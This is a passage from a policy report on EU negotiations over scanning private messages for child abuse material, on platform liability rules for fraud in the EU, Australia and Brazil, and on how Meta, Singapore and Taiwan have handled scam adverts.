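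Supporters have a good reply on due process, however. A detection order would at least move the decision from the company to a court or an independent authority, so someone who cares mainly about due process might well prefer it to voluntary scanning. Even a legal opinion from the industry association DOTEurope, *Prevention and combating CSA* (2024), proposes as one option that messaging providers could themselves ask the authorities to start the procedure for a detection order, though it concedes that this would address only some of the concerns.

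Opponents who accept judge-approved searches of suspects in effect agree that a court order is better than leaving the decision to platforms. They disagree with ECLAG about whether the order may cover people who are not suspects.

### Spending on suspects and prevention

Opponents want the authorities to investigate suspects instead of scanning everyone, and they want platforms to make abuse harder to commit. A 2021 study for the European Parliament's civil liberties committee recommended monitoring only people already under suspicion, according to The Progressive Post. DOTEurope's opinion asks for stronger measures to reduce risk before any detection, with voluntary scanning as a possible later step. Britain's limits on strangers contacting children are an example of a measure to reduce risk.

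Searching only individual suspects requires investigators to have a suspect first, and a platform's report is one way to find one. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, governments in the Council insist that the amount of abuse material found must not fall below what voluntary scanning finds now, and they fear that it would if companies could search only individual users. Spain's representative told colleagues that Spanish civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That example supports searching public posts, to which opponents object least, but offers little evidence for searching private messages.

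Some governments have also unintentionally strengthened the opponents' case. According to leaked minutes reported by Meister, these governments doubt that detection orders against suspects would add much, because the police can already demand a suspect's data from the provider and examine it themselves. If the police have that power, opponents can ask why anyone needs a new scanning system as well.

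The claim about money is the least secure of the four. Companies would pay for most of the scanning, so cancelling the duty would not by itself pay for more detectives. Scanning does take police away from other work where they spend their time sorting through false reports. Supporters also deny that anyone has to choose between scanning and prevention, since the Commission's proposal puts risk assessment and prevention before any detection order. Settling the matter would require knowing how many children each approach protects for the same money. A representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft has pointed out that the Commission's own review of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

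### How the EU proposal lost its compulsory scanning

The European Commission published its proposal on 11 May 2022. Its detection orders could apply to both hosting and messaging services and could cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which in practice meant scanning on the user's device. That brought cryptographers into the dispute, and on 4 July 2023 more than 300 scientists from 32 countries published the first open letter, which had more than 450 signatories within two weeks.

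The Council's lawyers concluded the same year that scanning everyone's communications without suspicion was unlawful. In November 2023 the Parliament's civil liberties committee adopted its report, which became the Parliament's negotiating position. The Parliament kept compulsory orders but aimed them at suspects. A judicial authority would have to approve each order, which would be time-limited and a last resort. It also rejected scanning on users' devices.

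The governments took two years longer to agree. On 9 September 2025, more than 500 scientists signed another letter against the plan. On 26 November the Council adopted a mandate that dropped compulsory scanning and would instead make the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. Recital 17a states that nothing in the regulation imposes detection obligations on providers.

Not all critics saw this as a victory. EFF welcomed the end of the requirement to scan encrypted messages but still had concerns about the rest. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the Council that voluntary scanning also endangered fundamental rights, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. Mullvad, which sells privacy software, told TechRadar that the governments were laying the groundwork for future mass surveillance.

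With both positions settled, the Council, the Parliament and the Commission began negotiating a common text in meetings called trilogues. By late May 2026 they had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the law. The Parliament had insisted on this. According to a Council document from July, it refused to discuss detection at all unless encryption was protected. France's representative later called the exclusion the governments' concession to the Parliament.

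It is hard to measure how much of this the campaigners achieved. EDRi's *Is this the most criticised draft EU law of all time?* claims that every formal legal and technical assessment had found that the measures could violate rights disproportionately. The governments' retreat followed years of such criticism, but also a warning from their own lawyers and opposition from several member states. The scientists' demand that only suspects' messages be open to scanning is close to the Parliament's position. The Council has only partly accepted the scientists' case, dropping compulsion but keeping searches of people who are not suspects.

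### What the negotiators still dispute

In 2022 the Commission proposed a duty to detect that included broad scanning. The governments want to allow broad scanning without requiring it, while the Parliament would keep the duty but narrow the scanning.

| Question | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2026 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authorities compel a service to search private content? | Yes | Yes | No |
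| Whose content? | Everyone on the service, or on the risky part of it | Suspected users or groups | Users in general |
| Who approves the search? | A court or independent authority | A judge | The company decides |
| What may it look for? | Abuse images and grooming | Known images only | At least nine governments want known images, new images and grooming |

The Council column does not show some disagreement among governments. According to an internal German cable of 18 November, several governments would leave out grooming and some want to cover only known images, while France and Hungary insist on including grooming. In June, Italy, Poland and Austria were still critical of any scanning of private chats by companies. In Germany, a coalition of campaign groups has accused the interior ministry of backing suspicionless scanning in Brussels, although the government had ruled it out the year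 before.

The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, produced a deal on the tasks of the EU Centre but not on private messages. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had proposed "search plans", in which a service would describe its detection technology and its safeguards against error. The searches would focus on specific parts of a service or, where possible, on individual users. The words "where possible" would let a company keep scanning everyone in part of its service whenever it judged narrower targeting impossible. Even the German negotiators did not understand what a search plan was, and they had rejected the idea before the talks.

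The Irish presidency later acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Summarising the presidency's note, Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that some governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose any order that leads to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept a review after the event, but the presidency insists that no safeguard may prevent or delay voluntary scanning. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would prevent or delay it, so careful drafting could not resolve the dispute.

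The Parliament's negotiators are no more flexible. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. Her view has support beyond the negotiating team. In July, when members voted on reviving the interim scanning law that had lapsed in April, they voted 322 to 255 for an amendment limiting scans to suspects identified by the judiciary, but it failed because it needed an absolute majority of 361.

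According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the presidency then considered bypassing the negotiators and taking the matter to the leaders of the Parliament's political groups. The presidency denied having contacted the leaders.

A leaked Irish draft has also reopened the question of encryption. According to the German bar association, it removes the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow companies to scan them on users' phones. The draft is only one side's proposal, but the exclusion agreed in the spring is now less secure than it looked. Reuter reports that negotiators are also discussing a package that would keep voluntary scanning and add wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called the idea ridiculous because the debate had been about whether to choose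 mass surveillance or targeted measures, and the package would bring in both.

The member states' ambassadors discussed a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. The day before, Breyer (2026) had predicted in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that they would approve one. On the afternoon of 2 December, Reuter confirmed the meeting but gave no result, and thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish on schedule.

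EU negotiators meet again on 8 December for what Fight Chat Control (2026), a campaign site, calls the seventh and potentially final trilogue. If they fail to agree, the interim law stays in force until April 2028. Companies could then keep scanning unencrypted messages by choice, but the EU would still have no law allowing courts to order it.

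## The case for regulating results instead of tools

Some lawmakers would rather hold a platform responsible for the harm or risk its service creates and let it choose between classifiers, identity checks on advertisers, more staff or a safer design. The EU's main platform law takes this approach, Australia has done something similar for fraud, and Brazil's Supreme Court has imposed a version of it in a ruling.

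Some of these rules only loosely regulate results. The fraud laws can make firms pay for actual losses, but the others mainly require platforms to take sensible precautions, so a firm can comply with them while a good deal of harm continues.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party will then weigh the cost of precautions against the losses they prevent.

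Suppose a fraudulent investment advert reaches 100,000 people, and 50 of them lose €2,000 each, a total of €100,000. If every viewer spent five minutes checking the advertiser, that would take more than 8,000 hours. The platform could check once, for perhaps €200, but it has little financial reason to do so if it earns money from the advert and bears none of the loss. Making it liable for even a tenth of the losses would change that, and the government would not need to know which check works best. If the platform found identity checks more effective than a classifier, it could spend its money on those, whereas a legal duty to use detection tools might make it buy the classifier anyway.

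In real frauds it is harder to say who could prevent the loss most cheaply, because several firms handle each one. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation puts much of the cost on banks. Lawmakers argue that banks have better technology for spotting impersonation than their customers do, according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*. But the negotiators declined to require refunds for every victim because of the expense and the risk that customers would become less careful, according to the agreed text, published as the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026). Platforms are also well placed to prevent fraud, since they can see a fraudulent advert before anyone has paid, while the bank sees only the payment.

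The argument also depends on a loss that somebody can measure and claim, such as €2,000 lost to fraud. A child in an abuse image may not know the image exists, and no payment to a bank or a parent reflects the damage. Liability therefore suits fraud much better than CSAM, whereas detection software performs better on CSAM. Ofcom trusts the tools for CSAM images but has postponed its measure on fraud.

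### Why a law might avoid naming a tool

A law that required a specific technology could keep companies using it after better tools appeared. If a legislature had required hash matching in 2009, when PhotoDNA appeared, companies could still comply today with software that misses every newly generated image. They would have no legal reason to buy anything better, and offenders would know exactly what to evade. The preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, likewise states that technology-neutral requirements should encourage innovation.

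The argument for regulating results is stronger against a statute that requires specific tools than against a code that a regulator can revise. Britain's codes name hash matching but allow alternatives, and Ofcom can add new tools, though slowly. Regulating results also leaves companies less certain about what the law requires, because a platform that designs its own precautions may learn years later that the regulator considers them inadequate.

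### Risk duties in the Digital Services Act

Under Article 34 of the DSA, the largest platforms and search engines must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, stresses that these are risks arising from how a service is built and used, so the duty covers more than individual posts. The Act puts them in four groups:

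- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the platform has found. It lists options, such as changing the recommendation system, advertising system or moderation process, but makes none of them compulsory. An outside auditor paid by the platform checks its compliance each year. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 8 still forbids governments from imposing general monitoring.

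Enforcement has been slow, and the first penalty did not test the risk duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, including through a misleading verification badge. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. That was the largest DSA penalty up to then, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026).

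Cases about children's safety and addictive design show that a risk duty can cover harms that detection tools miss. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 because features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". No classifier could find that harm by examining videos one at a time, since every video might be harmless. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

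The case closest to AI detection concerns scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of these adverts nor done enough to reduce it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta paid too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures, and failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

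The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, so the preliminary finding took more than two and a half years. According to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. If that is right, the yearly reports and audits did not achieve their purpose, and only the threat of a fine might. The European consumer organisation BEUC had asked the Commission to speed up, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*. A company that expects any penalty to take several years can treat the assessment as paperwork in the meantime.

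### Making platforms repay fraud losses

Liability for losses doesn't have to wait for a regulator to finish an investigation. The EU's Payment Services Regulation would create one form of it, through the following chain:

1. Someone tells a platform about fraudulent content. Banks must do so without undue delay when a payment fraud originates in something published online.
2. The platform fails to remove the content quickly, and so loses the DSA's protection from liability for what its users post.
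3. The content leads to a payment that the customer did not authorise, or to one that the customer made because a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank.
4. The bank refunds the customer and reclaims the money from the platform.

Allen & Overy's *Layer two* explains that a sufficiently clear notice gives a platform "actual knowledge" of the item it concerns. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* accordingly presents the rule as applying to platforms that are told about fraud and leave it up. The agreed text is slightly wider, because a platform can also lose its protection without a notice if it knew of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the fraud.

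The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the Parliament has scheduled the final vote for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks are unlikely to reclaim anything under it before autumn 2028.

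The liability rule also covers less fraud than the phrase "platform liability" suggests. The Portugal Brief points out that the refund for impersonation does not protect someone who pays a stranger posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. If a fake celebrity endorsement persuades a victim to transfer savings to a sham investment firm, the bank normally owes no refund under these rules, so it has nothing to reclaim from the platform. If the same advert leads to a page that steals the victim's card details, and the thieves then use the card, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank can refund the victim and reclaim the money from the platform. Much of the investment fraud that worries the Commission may therefore fall outside the rule.

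Timing and proof will limit platforms' liability further. A bank often learns of a scam only after a customer has paid, so its warning comes too late to make the platform liable for that first payment unless someone had already reported the advert or other facts should have alerted the platform. The bank must also connect the payment to particular content, and it may have little evidence beyond the customer's memory of an advert.

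Besides liability, negotiators wrote a specific precaution into the law, despite the preference for leaving the means open. Very large platforms must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation and refuse the advert if they don't get it. Where automated tools can do so proportionately, platforms must also try to check that the proof is reliable, for example against public registers. Checking who the advertiser is avoids some of the difficulty of judging whether an investment exists. But a fraudster can disguise an investment advert as a news story, and the platform won't ask for proof unless its software or staff recognise it as an investment advert.

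Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires regulated firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, to report intelligence about them and to respond to victims. The duties apply to a sector once the minister designates it. The government named banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms (social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging) as the first sectors. More detailed codes can follow for each sector.

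Australian scam victims don't get automatic refunds, but they can complain to the firm and then to an outside dispute body. A firm that failed in its duties may have to compensate the victim, and several firms can split the compensation. The Australian approach fits the economic argument better than the EU rule because a platform can owe money for any kind of scam it should have prevented, whether or not a bank has paid first. The drawback is that somebody must decide in each case what steps would have been reasonable. The largest civil penalty is about A$50 million, three times the benefit the firm gained, or 30% of its turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest.

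### Brazil's test of systemic failure

Until 2025, Brazil's 2014 internet law generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. On 26 June 2025 the country's Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that this rule was partly unconstitutional, and set out a new scheme to apply until Congress legislates.

A platform now becomes liable for most illegal content if it ignores a notice. Liability for defamation, and for content on email and private messaging services, still requires a court order. For paid adverts, boosted posts and networks of bots, the court presumes the platform is liable even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

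The duty of care applies to a list of grave harms when they circulate on a massive scale. The list includes terrorism, attacks on democracy, encouragement of suicide, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, sexual crimes against children, and human trafficking. A platform is liable for a "systemic failure", meaning that it did not adopt adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. A single illegal post that slips through does not meet this standard and falls under the ordinary notice rule.

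Under this test, a platform that misses some terrorist videos has not necessarily failed, because every detector makes errors and the judge looks at the system as a whole. But the court also defined adequate measures as those that, given the state of the art, provide the highest levels of safety for the platform's type of activity. If rival platforms use classifiers that work, a platform without one will struggle to meet that standard. The definition doesn't tie the law to a particular technology, but it requires more of platforms as technology improves.

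### Liability as a detection duty under another name

Critics of this approach object that a firm facing large losses will scan everything and remove too much, whatever freedom the law gives it on paper. A simple calculation shows why. Let *L* be what a platform expects to pay for leaving up a harmful item, *C* what it loses by removing a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the item is harmful. Removal is the cheaper choice when

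$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If *L* is €1,000 and *C* is €1, the platform saves money by removing anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The hypothetical classifier described earlier, whose flags were right only 0.24% of the time at Microsoft's base rate, exceeds that threshold. A profit-seeking firm would therefore act on its flags, deleting more than 400 harmless items for every harmful one.

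The calculation assumes that the platform pays for every harmful item, whether or not it knew about it. Under the EU's payment rules, however, a platform usually becomes liable only after it receives a notice. This gives platforms a reason to delete whatever people report, including lawful adverts reported by a competitor, but little reason to search for harmful items themselves. The agreed text also rules out any general obligation to monitor, so a scammer can post a new copy of a deleted advert and it can stay up until someone reports it.

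The objection is much stronger against the other three regimes. Australia's Act contains the word "detect". Brazil's presumption for paid adverts applies without notice. In the Meta case, the Commission's suggested remedies include "effective proactive and reactive measures to detect and act on scam ads". Meta could propose something else, but a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover would be taking a serious risk if it did not look for scams at all.

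So for some harms these laws do amount to a duty to search, but the platform still chooses where to search and with what tools. It can verify advertisers before they publish, or look for accounts that post hundreds of adverts an hour, and leave ordinary users' posts alone. Paid adverts are also far fewer than posts, and the platform already has a commercial relationship with the people who place them. Liability for adverts does not imply a need to scan everything, as liability for every message might.

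Defenders of liability reply that the law can also make over-removal expensive. If each wrongful removal cost the platform a further €100 in the example above, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 9%, and the platform would need better software or a human check before deleting anything. These defenders suggest safe harbours for firms that take reasonable care, audits that count wrongful removals, and penalties for both kinds of error. Existing laws include parts of this approach.

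| Law | Must the platform search? | What happens if it removes too much? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In effect, where the risk is serious enough | Users can appeal; fines are possible in principle |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Not beyond checks on financial advertisers | No penalty of its own; the DSA's appeals apply |
| Australia's scams Act | Yes, through reasonable steps | The firm may lose its legal immunity |
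| Brazil's Supreme Court ruling | Yes, for the listed grave harms | A court can restore the post, without damages |

A safe harbour that protects a careful platform when harmful content slips through lowers *L* and reduces the pressure to delete. Australia's instead protects a firm that blocks something while it investigates a suspected scam, which lowers *C* and increases that pressure. The Act limits this effect by requiring the firm to act in good faith and proportionately, to block for no more than 28 days, and to promptly undo the block if the activity turns out not to be a scam. Brazil's ruling is the most lopsided, because a platform can owe damages for leaving a post up but none for taking it down, even when a judge later orders it restored.

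The DSA comes closest to treating both missed harm and wrongful removal as breaches. A platform must explain its removals, hear appeals, respect freedom of expression when it enforces its terms, and assess risks to that freedom. It must also publish indicators of the accuracy of its automated moderation, including a possible error rate. But the Act does not specifically require auditors to sample removed posts and report how many were lawful, so the public depends largely on the platform's own figures. Neither the X fine nor the AliExpress fine punished excessive removal.

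The Payment Services Regulation has the fullest set of safeguards, but they protect bank customers. A bank must monitor payments for fraud and suspend any that it has objectively justified reasons to suspect, or bear the loss. It must also carry out legitimate payments, and it cannot treat a payment as suspicious only because it is unusual. If it refuses a payment, it must give reasons and, where applicable, a way to correct the refusal, unless another law forbids disclosure. The receiving bank has to send money back only when the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible", a threshold that negotiators set high to discourage banks from turning customers away. The same regulation makes platforms liable for fraud they leave online, but it has no matching rule to protect honest advertisers whose campaigns they take down.

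## Whether platforms act without a legal duty: scam adverts and voluntary scanning

A detection duty adds little if platforms already search as hard as the tools allow. How hard they search depends partly on their financial incentives. A platform earns revenue from a scam advert until somebody removes it, whereas it earns nothing from an image of child abuse and risks its reputation by hosting one. On the whole, the largest companies do make more effort against abuse images than against scams, as these incentives would suggest.

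### How platforms look for scam adverts

Platforms have more information about an advert than about an ordinary post, because the advertiser has opened an account, paid for the advert, chosen an audience and supplied a link. Much of what the public knows about how platforms use this information comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters began reporting on the documents in November 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series.

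In one method, software uses signals such as an account's age and earlier violations to estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta calculates this probability before the auctions for advertising space. Platforms using this method don't have to establish whether an advertised investment exists, but a fraudster who steals or rents an established account also acquires its good record.

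Facial matching helps detect scam adverts that use a celebrity's face. When an advert already looks suspicious, the software converts the face in it into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for the celebrity's profile pictures. A match shows only who is in the picture. The platform still has to decide whether the advert is a scam, because celebrities also appear in genuine adverts. The method protects only people whose faces the platform has on file.

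The fraud usually happens on the website behind the advert, so software also follows the link and examines that page. Fraudsters respond with cloaking, in which their server shows the platform's checker a harmless shop and sends real visitors to a fake investment site. Singapore will require Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check adverts for links that hide their real destination, according to *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026).

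Platforms can also check who an advertiser is before accepting any money. This makes scanning content more useful, because a banned fraudster can't simply open another account under an invented name. But identity checks aren't foolproof. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its advertising business in China, found that fraudsters used AI to forge identity documents.

### What Meta did with its fraud scores

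In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10.1% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts. He declined to give a corrected figure.

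Meta's use of its fraud scores matters more for a detection duty than the revenue does. Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more in ad auctions, a practice Meta called "penalty bids". Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

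Suppose the scores are accurate, and 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. About 800 are fraudsters, and they all keep their accounts, though Meta may still remove some of their adverts. Under the formula from the previous section, a platform that acts only above 95% behaves as if banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad for it as keeping a dishonest one. A ban can ruin a small business, so there is good reason to want strong evidence. But concern for honest advertisers does less to explain some of Meta's other rules. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

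In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not allow the team that vetted suspect advertisers to take action that would reduce total revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. Revenue lost from honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

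Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's warning systems had already flagged. A law that only required Meta to install fraud-detection software would have changed little, because Meta had the software and chose not to act on many of its results. An effective law would have to change the threshold at which Meta acts, either by setting it directly or by making it expensive for Meta to miss or tolerate fraud.

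Meta's definition of a scam was also too narrow in places. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people in the city. Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand and job adverts from people posing as large technology companies. A classifier that enforced Meta's rules perfectly would have let these scams through.

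China provides the clearest evidence of what Meta could do when it tried. Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of its 2024 advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered the team's closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even on that account, most of the gain from this voluntary effort disappeared soon after it ended.

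In its defence, Meta said that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025 by early November, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it may not mean that users saw fewer scams, because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users.

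Other measures of success can also mislead. In 2024, when Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advert library for scams, Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. This removed scams from the platform, but it cleaned up the regulators' sample more thoroughly than the platform as a whole. Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Stone said it wasn't misleading, because fewer scams in the library means fewer scams on the platform. A government that regulates results will need samples that the company can't predict.

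### What a fine has to compete with

In a November 2024 document, Meta's staff concluded that the $3.5 billion the company earned every six months from the riskiest scam adverts almost certainly exceeded the likely cost of regulatory settlements. Elsewhere they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

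Larger liabilities would change the comparison. The maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, 6% of worldwide turnover, would have been nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's staff calculated that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion.

Since the documents became public, authorities have acted, but mostly without a final result. Two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Rhode Island followed in October 2026, alleging that Meta had profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Meta disputes the Virgin Islands' allegations. In another suit, it argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of preventing a user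 from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

In a preliminary finding announced on 3 December 2026, the European Commission suggested remedies beyond detection software, including verifying advertisers, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks.

### Singapore's orders to Meta

Singapore has gone further than most countries in telling platforms what to do. Its Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police order a designated service to introduce a particular system or process. On 24 September 2025, the police gave Meta six days to act against Facebook adverts, accounts and pages impersonating senior officials, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025).

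The police then saw fewer Facebook scams that impersonated those officials, though the authorities published no figure for the decrease. Scammers switched to impersonating people the order did not cover, so the police issued a second order in January 2026 covering other office holders and people at high risk of impersonation, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) explains. The new order required facial recognition for notable Facebook users in Singapore by the end of June.

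Scammers can adapt again. In October 2026 the police warned of Facebook adverts in which AI-generated officers offered to recover money lost to earlier scams (Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026)). If these officers are invented, a facial-matching system has no real person to compare them with.

Wider statistics suggest that Singapore's approach as a whole has helped. Chua (2026), in *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*, reported that scam cases on five designated companies' services, including Meta's, fell by 36.5% in 2025, from 31,184 to 19,787. Subtracting these from the national totals leaves a fall of only about 14% in all other cases, from 20,317 to 17,521. The larger fall on regulated services is consistent with regulation working, although scammers and victims may also have moved elsewhere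 for other reasons.

The first order to Meta can explain little of that fall because it came in the last week of September. The police attribute the fall to earlier codes of practice, in force since June 2024. But cases of scammers posing as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025 across all channels, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

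The improvement continued in the first half of 2026, when scam cases fell by 14.4%. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits orders to Apple, Google and Meta and several other measures, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. The force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026) reports at least 246 cases of phishing through social media adverts between July and early October, with losses of at least S$1.4 million.

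Sharing information has also produced results. In July, Meta acted against 3.64 million dormant "shell pages" after a police tip-off (Sun, 2026, *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams*). Content scanners can't assess a page that has published nothing, so outside evidence about the people behind it can be more useful than a better classifier.

In September The Star reported an increase in the maximum fine for breaching an order, from S$1 million to S$10 million (*Online account mules face jail under Singapore's new anti-scam laws*, 2026). The earlier maximum is a small fraction of the $135 million in revenue that Meta was willing to lose to enforcement in half a year.

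### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta's documents contain better evidence on advertiser verification, because the company measured its effect. Verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

Taiwan's government reports much larger reductions. It first required checks only on advertisers of financial products. Disappointed by Meta's response, it extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its whole profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Over the following year, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the rate of investment scam adverts fell by 96% and the rate of adverts impersonating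 someone fell by 94%.

Meta tested the immediate effect of verification on scam adverts generally, while the ministry reported the change over a year in two kinds of scam that it had targeted. During that year the ministry also ran a portal for public reports and used its own AI system to scan Meta's adverts. The 29% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of verification alone, and the larger figures show what a combination of measures might achieve.

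However, Meta also found in its tests that much of the harm moved abroad. When an unverified advertiser could no longer reach people in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same adverts more often in other countries the advertiser had selected, which recovered much of the lost revenue. In November 2025 a Reuters reporter placed test adverts promising a 10% weekly return. Meta's system excluded Taiwan and Singapore but let the adverts run in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 users saw them.

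A national rule can therefore protect a country's residents partly by shifting scams to people elsewhere. A rule in a market as large as the EU would protect more people, but it could increase the number of scams shown in countries without such rules.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8% through lost advertising. They thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks. In late 2024 they planned to announce a voluntary scheme, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. He also said that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers.

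Google, by contrast, announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. This is evidence that platforms sometimes act without a legal duty. It also shows that a duty would not require Meta to do anything a competitor had found impossible. Chee reports that Singapore's August 2026 code requires Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers against government records by 31 January 2027.

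### Two gaps in the EU's permission to scan

Companies face different incentives with child abuse images than with scam adverts. The EU law that permits them to scan private messages has lapsed twice, which should show how much scanning they do without it.

The first gap began in December 2020, when EU confidentiality rules started to cover messaging services before legislators had agreed on an exemption for scanning. Facebook stopped scanning during this gap and, by ECLAG's count, the material found and removed fell by 58%. The exemption became law in 2021, and scanning resumed.

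The second gap came after members of the European Parliament rejected an extension of the exemption on 26 March 2026, by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026)). Catherine De Bolle, who heads the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern the same day, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Germany's federal police, the BKA, warned of a "drastic" drop in tip-offs. The law firm Freshfields wrote that providers would have no legal cover for scanning private communications (Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026)).

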